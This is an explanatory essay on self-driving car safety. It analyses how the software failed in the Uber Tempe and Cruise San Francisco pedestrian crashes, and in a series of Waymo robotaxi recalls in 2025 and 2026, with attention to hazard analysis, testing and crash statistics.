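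The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while possibly impaired by drugs as contributing factors. This ranking makes sense for a test programme that relied on a person to catch the software's errors. It is less useful to people building driverless cars, because the main lessons for them are the merged state and the missing goal.

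### A common event with a rare outcome

People crossing away from crosswalks weren't rare. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. The central reservation beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a path, and signs prohibiting crossing. Uber trained its operators to handle jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but its path prediction software left jaywalking out.

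The road had no recorded pedestrian deaths or injuries in the ten years before the crash. Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. A team that ranked hazards by how often they had caused a crash would have ranked rear-end collisions first and left pedestrians off the list.

Hazard analysis could have revealed the problem without any probabilities. An analyst listing when failing to brake is unsafe would only have needed to include a person crossing away from a crosswalk, then check what the software predicted for that person.

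Simulation could also have found the failure, but the environment model would have needed people who cross anywhere and a classifier whose label for an object can change. Many simulators give the driving software the true class of every object. In such a simulator, Herzberg would have been labeled a pedestrian throughout, the software could have projected her path from her speed, and the car might well have passed the test. A tester could instead treat the label as a disturbance and let a search program choose it. With four classes and one choice per second, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences over six seconds, few enough to simulate them all.

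The test cars' logs were another source. If the software treats a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second as stationary, its predicted position is wrong by 1.4 metres after one second. A monitor that compared predictions with outcomes could have collected such errors from earlier, harmless encounters with jaywalkers. But to recognise that the "vehicle" and the "other" were the same object, it would have needed the history that the planner discarded.

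### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber had addressed each of the faults in the sequence. The software now kept an object's history when its class changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point. Uber had removed action suppression, the car could brake hard to make an unavoidable impact less severe, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber also put two people in each car again, added a system that detects when the driver looks away, and set up a separate safety department.

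Uber then replayed the crash with the new software and reported that the car would have identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The replay is good evidence that the changes fixed this case, but much weaker evidence about other cases, since the engineers already knew what they were looking for. Uber also reported that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, compared with a limit of 45 mph in Tempe.

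The NTSB can only recommend changes. It asked the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, to require safety reports from companies that test automated cars, and asked Arizona to approve test plans in advance. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another company in the field.

### The second movement in San Francisco

The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023 is harder to study because the main evidence comes from the company. Cruise (2024) filed a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with the California Public Utilities Commission, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Large parts of the analysis are blacked out, and Stanford CIS (2024) points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merges the timelines from the two documents and advises readers to assume that both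 present Cruise as favourably as possible.

An empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, with oncoming traffic blocking her way. The robotaxi had been tracking her for half a minute by then and had classified her correctly.

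| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side collision |
| 0.2 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.8 | The car stops and, about a twentieth of a second later, starts to pull over |
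| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph |

She survived with severe injuries. The car stopped because of a fault response to the wheel speeds. The software never determined that someone was underneath. According to Koopman, without that fault response the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (about 30 metres).

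Exponent attributes the second movement to the software recording the crash as a side collision. After a crash, the software could make an emergency stop or pull over to the outermost lane, and a side collision led it to pull over. It got the type of collision wrong because its track of the object didn't match the woman's position. Koopman adds that the car's own body blocked much of the lidar's view of her at close range, and that a map error helped trigger the movement. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car didn't detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

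The changing labels made no difference at this stage, unlike in Tempe. After a collision, Cruise's software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle like a pedestrian, so Exponent ruled out the woman's intermittent classification as a cause of the pull-over. The design was sensible, but it couldn't help when the software misjudged the object's location.

### The fact that the car lost

After the impact, the car's state did not include the person under it. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. Before the impact, the software had tracked a pedestrian a few metres away, then lost track of her before the car hit something. Koopman describes this as "forgetting" her.

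The redactions make it impossible to tell whether the software lacked a variable to represent an object beneath the car, which would be an omission, or had one and failed to set it, which would be a misjudgement. The side-collision error was a misjudgement in either case, because the correct response, an emergency stop, was already available.

A clearer omission came earlier in the sequence, when the software checked whether the woman or the Nissan would cross the robotaxi's path but did not check whether the two might hit each other. Nearly five seconds before the robotaxi's impact, the software's predictions for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. Its state included both road users, but it had no transition in which one struck the other, so the robotaxi kept its speed after the Nissan hit her.

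Exponent thinks that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, and that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to what the Nissan did. I find that hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided her completely. The Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that point. Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for speeding up while she was still crossing its lane, because its software predicted with high confidence that she would be gone by the time it arrived.

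Once the car had stopped, staying put was the right choice even if its software couldn't locate her. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone is under the car after it has hit an object and lost track of it. Under the penalties from the freeway example, with a dragging counted as a fatal crash, moving carries an expected penalty of 0.01 × 10 million = 100,000, compared with 3,600 for waiting an hour for a person to check. The 1% is invented, but waiting an hour is better at any probability above 0.036%. Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

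### Searches that stop at the collision

The dangerous state in the Cruise crash was a person under a stopped car. Cruise staff called the sequence that led to it "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", which is fair as a description of that exact sequence, since a scenario writer is unlikely to have listed a pedestrian whom one car throws in front of another. But a person can end up under a stopped car in many simpler ways. A cyclist can slip on a wet road, or someone can collapse in front of the car. Each is rare, and the designer needs to plan for their combined probability. Someone could have found this state by asking when the command "pull over" would be dangerous, without imagining the actual sequence.

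A search program would have had more trouble finding the dragging. Adaptive stress testing and model checkers such as STAMINA stop at the first failure. If the requirement is "never hit a pedestrian", they stop at the impact, before the dragging begins. To find the dragging, a tester would need another requirement, such as "never move while a person is under the car", and a simulator that keeps running after the collision.

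That simulator's environment model would have to contain road users who hit each other, bodies that fall and lie on the road, and sensor blind spots caused by the car's own bodywork at close range. Many driving simulators have none of these. Scenario generators that send a vehicle into the test car's path wouldn't have produced this crash either, because the person, not the Nissan, entered the robotaxi's lane. It would have been cheaper to use a test track, where engineers could have laid a dummy in front of the wheels, let the car run over it, and watched what the car did next.

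### The end of Cruise's robotaxis

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. In meetings that day with NHTSA and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, staff played or tried to play the full video over poor internet connections, but did not mention the dragging. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, it said, the company had failed to disclose the car's second movement, when it dragged the woman. Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise for the suspension.

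On 7 November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The recall notice, as NHTSA quotes it, describes a car that might pull over when it should stay still, for instance after hitting "a pedestrian positioned low on the ground". Cruise's description of the defect doesn't mention a second vehicle, so it is much broader than the sequence its staff had called unrealistic.

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that after the 2023 crash, Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its staff and cancelled its expansion plans. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations. General Motors, which owned Cruise, announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi programme.

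### How much one crash can show

A single crash can refute a claim that something can't happen, and good logs can show the mechanism in detail, but one crash is very weak evidence of frequency. If Uber's cars drove the Tempe route 50,000 times with one fatal crash, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about one in 9,000 trips to one in 2 million. Even that interval overstates how precisely we know the rate, because the route was picked for the calculation only because the crash happened there.

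The crash rate also understates how often a car meets a situation its model leaves out. The Tempe crash required an unstable label, discarded history and an operator who was looking down. She looked down 34% of the time. If she would have prevented the crash whenever she was watching the road, and her glances were unrelated to the traffic, then for each crash there would be about two similar encounters in which she braked in time. There would be many more in which the pedestrian reached the kerb before the car arrived, though only the fleet's logs could show how many.

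In both crashes, the software lost information it needed about a person its sensors had already detected. But investigators studied these crashes closely because they were so severe, so they aren't a random sample to generalize from. NHTSA had opened its Cruise investigation after reports of two crashes involving pedestrians and two incidents in which cars encroached on people in crosswalks. Those reports suggest a wider problem with pedestrians, but they don't indicate that the cause was the same each time.

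The crashes are more useful as test cases, because any company can check whether its software keeps an object's history when the object's label changes, and whether its car will move after running over a dummy. If regulators collected the results from every company, they would learn more about how common these two faults are than they could from a third crash.

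## Waymo's robotaxis in 2025 and 2026

One crash is weak evidence of how often a fault occurs, but Waymo's fleet has had a series of related faults. Between May 2025 and November 2026, the company filed six safety recalls with NHTSA over situations its robotaxis had mishandled. Two of them concern closed freeway lanes, a real-world version of the road crew in the freeway example.

Waymo owns all the cars in these recalls and usually repairs them with a software update, without bringing them back to a garage. American law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to report it. A recall covers every car with the faulty software, so the number of vehicles recalled mostly reflects the size of the fleet, not how often cars failed.

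| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Probable kind of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit barriers across their path | Unclear |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped, then drove on too early | Wrong priority |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed down, then drove on into the water | Wrong response to a detected hazard |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove past closure signs or between cones | Wrong priority, failed recognition or both |
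| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | Unclear |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after losing sight of an officer | Lost information |

Waymo writes the filings itself, and in the four from May 2025 to June 2026 it left the field for the defect's cause blank or marked it "not reported". The last column is therefore based on Waymo's descriptions of the defect elsewhere on the form and, for the November recalls, on press accounts of the documents.

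Reports disagree about the size of the November recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that put it at 3,871 vehicles, but that is the figure for the June recall, so someone probably copied it. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites the new recall documents and gives 4,488 vehicles for each recall, apparently the whole driverless fleet.

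### Gates and chains

In May 2024, NHTSA asked Waymo about seven collisions with gates and chains since December 2022. Waymo later told the agency about nine more. None of the 16 caused an injury.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barrier or how it responded. That covers almost every possible cause, from software that had no category for a chain across a driveway to software that recognised the chain but planned badly.

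Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA asked about it. By 26 December 2024, the company had installed a new software release across its fleet that it said made such collisions much less likely. The filing includes no collision rate from before or after the release. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, while Waymo was still installing the update, so it isn't clear which version that car had.

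### School buses

Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

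The software represented the bus and began with the right action, but then gave higher priority to keeping out of the way. This was a misjudgement that adding states to the model would not have prevented. The features for priority vehicles were older than the August release and had not caused this behaviour before, so miles driven with earlier releases were no evidence that those features were safe in combination with the new release.

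Waymo found the fault fairly quickly through monitoring. It had installed the release widely by mid-September, and the first known case came on 22 September. In October, engineers noticed that cars were passing stopped buses more often and traced the cause. Waymo installed the repair on all the cars between 5 and 17 November. It knows of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

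But Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses. Austin's school district listed 19 cases, at least five of them after Waymo had told the district about a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the repair had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that most of the incidents happened after the repair.

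That finding is less damning than it sounds because the faulty release was in use for about three months, while the period since the repair is about a year, with more cars on the road. Waymo says in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that it has received no citations since March 2026. This is some evidence of improvement, though schools close for the summer and a car can illegally pass a school bus without being cited.

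One possible explanation is that cars pass buses for several unrelated reasons. In the January 2026 case in Austin, a remote agent had wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the incident that prompted the agency's original investigation, in which a car came out of a side street to the right of a bus, drove across the front of it near students who were getting off, and turned left around it. A rule that stops a waiting car from moving off too early might not stop a car that approaches from the side.

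### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio during extreme weather. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and continued at a lower speed.

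The car's state therefore included the flood, and the fault was in how the car responded. If driving into deep water has the same penalty as a fatal crash in the freeway example, 10 million, and an emergency stop again has a penalty of 100, then stopping is better whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds one in 100,000. Slowing down is a sensible response to a large puddle. The software may have responded the same way to any water on a fast road, which would be a merged state, but the filing doesn't give enough detail to tell.

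Waymo's first remedy was to change the operational design domain, using weather controls and new maps to keep cars away from fast roads where and when flooding was more likely. Excluding a condition this way works only if the forecast and the map identify the flood before the car gets there, and apparently they didn't always do so. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. When the company filed the recall that month, it was still developing a permanent repair.

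### Construction zones, April to June 2026

According to CBS News, Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025, first in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone. Five more cars did something similar on 19 April. The road authorities had planned these closures. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars recognise and respond to closures.

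On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closure and entered lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

A passenger, Elliot Slade, described one of the May incidents in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. He said lanes were merging and other cars were "all over the place". There were construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up. Police chased it until it left the freeway. His account is consistent with the software prioritizing the merging traffic, though a passenger can't observe what the software calculated.

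Software that ranks a construction zone below another hazard must be able to represent construction zones, so Waymo's cars had a variable for at least some closures, which the 4,800-state freeway car lacks. When they failed to recognise a zone, the detector may have misread the cones, or the definition of "construction zone" may have been too narrow to include that layout. Engineers can correct a misreading by improving the detector, but a narrow definition would still group some closures with open road.

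Waymo took its cars off freeways again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. It started installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. All its driverless cars had the new version by 29 June.

The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones and gave those zones a higher priority. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. This last change is probably the most useful for unfamiliar closures, because the car can slow down before it has confidently identified the zone. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made it easier for remote agents to help a car that had entered one.

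### The autumn incidents and the freeway ban

According to Rivers, the November recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo said none involved a collision or injury.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles named two cases. In one, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. In the other, in early November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were making a "traffic break". Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for example while someone removes debris. The Waymo car briefly used the shoulder before the police blocked it.

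The DMV's statement, as reported by CBS News, gives no date for the Burlingame case, but according to Rivers it happened the day before the traffic break. The three cars may be the ones involved in the three incidents dated 9 November in the recall documents. If so, the traffic break was on 10 November, a day before the DMV acted.

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. The agency cited "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, and noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states too. It filed the two recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

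As of 30 November, Waymo had no permanent repair for the closed-lane fault. Its interim remedy was to stay off freeways, except for continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

A ban on freeways is much easier to enforce than a ban on roadworks, because a car can check on its map whether a road is a freeway. The freeway ban therefore reliably keeps the cars away from freeway roadworks, but it also rules out every ordinary freeway trip. The cars can still encounter closures on surface streets, where speeds are lower.

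### Did the repair extend to other closures?

The spring filing lists 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the autumn documents list 11 in 40 days. On these counts alone, the June software appears to have made little difference.

The counts can't establish that, because nobody outside Waymo knows how many closures its cars met in each period. Waymo restricted its freeway driving for part of the spring, and extended freeway service to Miami in May and to Austin in September. If the cars met five times as many closures in the autumn, their failure rate per closure fell by about 80%. The figures also list no incidents between late June and October. The cars may have had none, or Waymo's review may have gone back only to 1 October.

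The autumn incidents show that the June repair didn't solve the problem, but the reason is harder to determine. The repair may not have fully worked even at closures like those in May, or it may not have extended to closures with different signs, cones or road layouts. Waymo's reference to "unusual circumstances" suggests that the closures were different, but that is the company's own description, and the available accounts don't describe the layouts.

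The traffic break was a closure that didn't look like construction. No cones or signs marked the lanes, and no map could have listed the closure. Only the movement of the police cars showed that traffic had to stay back. Better recognition of construction equipment would not have helped the software. Hogan recalls being confused by his first traffic break. He slowed down and stayed behind the police without knowing what it was, because an officer who swerves across the road with lights on probably doesn't want to be passed.

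Engineers can choose how broad a range of situations a fix should cover. The rule "Don't cross a line of cones" covers many closures but not a traffic break. "Don't enter a space that others seem to be keeping clear" covers both, but it also applies to an empty carpool lane beside a traffic jam, so a car following it would slow down or stop unnecessarily much more often. A broad rule works best with a mild response, such as reducing speed.

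Engineers can find out how widely a repair works by testing it on closures they didn't use to develop it. In an invented example, they have recordings of 200 closures, use 150 for the repair and set aside 50 from other cities. The old software enters 20% of the closures in both sets. The new software enters 1% of the 150 and 15% of the 50. The repair has removed 95% of the failures at the closures used to develop it, but only 25% of those at the closures set aside.

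Training on more varied work zones probably helps, since Ghosh and colleagues' planner left the permitted lanes less often when its training data came from more cities. The 13 incidents in Waymo's June filing happened on three days in two metropolitan areas. Waymo probably also used many other recordings, but the filing lists only what the company changed and gives no results from closures set aside for testing.

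### An officer hidden by traffic

The recall on manual traffic control concerns junctions where a police officer overrides the normal rules. The most detailed public description is *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the filing by the car-news site AutoSpies. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer and the junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times confirms that the car obeyed the officer and then lost sight of them.

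If the software stores no record of an officer's order to wait, then once the officer is behind a truck, the car's state is the same as if there were no officer. Moving off would be right if there were no officer but is dangerous after the order, so the fault looks like a merged state. It could also be a misjudgement, if the software stored the order but dropped it too soon. Uber's software lost information in a similar way when it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions, as did Cruise's when it lost track of the woman under the car.

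If the software stores the order, it must also determine when the order expires. A car that waits for the officer to wave it on will wait indefinitely if the officer has left. It could ask a remote agent after a minute or so, if one is free. Waymo finished installing its own repair on 6 November, but the public accounts don't cover when a stored order expires.

### Fewer crashes, repeated failures

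Waymo's overall crash record improved over the same period. In 2025, the company reported 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the figures were 82% and 95%. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars, but an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that its crashes per million miles were falling. Waymo calculates its own human benchmark, but the insurers' institute also found far fewer injury crashes, so the choice of benchmark probably doesn't explain the whole advantage.

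Most of the failures behind the recalls don't appear in these figures. A car that drives through a construction zone or passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds miles to the record but no crash.

Even if the closed-lane incidents had led to 11 injury crashes in 40 days, Waymo's overall rate would have hidden the danger to road workers. At its pace in mid-2026, the fleet would drive about 22 million miles in that time, so the crashes would add 0.5 per million miles to its rate of 0.67. The total of about 1.2 would still be less than a third of the 3.77 that Waymo gives for human drivers.

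An average can hide a large local disadvantage in the same way. Suppose 1% of human drivers' injury crashes happen at roadworks, and over the same distance a robotaxi has ten times as many crashes there but 90% fewer everywhere else. For every 100 crashes human drivers have, the robotaxi has 10 at roadworks and 9.9 elsewhere. That is about 80% fewer crashes overall, but about half of them happen at roadworks.

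This evidence does not show that Waymo's cars handle closures worse than people do, because that comparison requires the number of failures per closure for both. Waymo says it provides over half a million trips a week, so 11 incidents in 40 days is about one per 260,000 trips. But most trips never reach a closed freeway lane. The failure rate would be about 1% if the fleet encountered 1,000 such lanes in that time, or 11% if it encountered 100. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, but the filings don't include a rate for them.

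In a 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped buses illegally before it decided on the recall. If Waymo published that rate and the same rate for its own cars, outsiders could check its claim, reported by BGR, that the updated software handles these buses better than people do.

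None of the 11 incidents in closed lanes involved a collision, but this is only weak evidence that driving there was harmless. The 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision per incident is about 24%. The true uncertainty is larger, because several cars may have entered the same closure in the same conditions, and such incidents aren't independent.

This clustering also distinguishes Waymo's cars from human drivers. If one person misreads a line of cones, the next driver may well read it correctly. Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so when one misreads a closure, others that arrive later that night are likely to misread it too. Five cars entered Phoenix construction zones on a single day in April, and seven entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on a single day in May. Shared software also lets Waymo correct every car within two weeks, as it did in June, but road crews remain exposed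 to the error until then.

The crash record also comes mostly from roads other than freeways. Judging by its recent pace, Waymo has driven at most about 125 million of its 271.3 million driverless miles since its freeway service began, and many of those were on city streets. The record is therefore good evidence about the streets where the cars drove but much weaker evidence about freeways.

Koopman's objection that overall totals can make unusual cases seem unimportant applies here even if the totals are correct. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver on city streets has good reason to use the overall crash rate, but a road authority deciding whether to send a crew out at night needs the failure rate at closures. The DMV's order separates the two situations in practice by banning driverless Waymo cars from freeways while letting them continue on surface streets.
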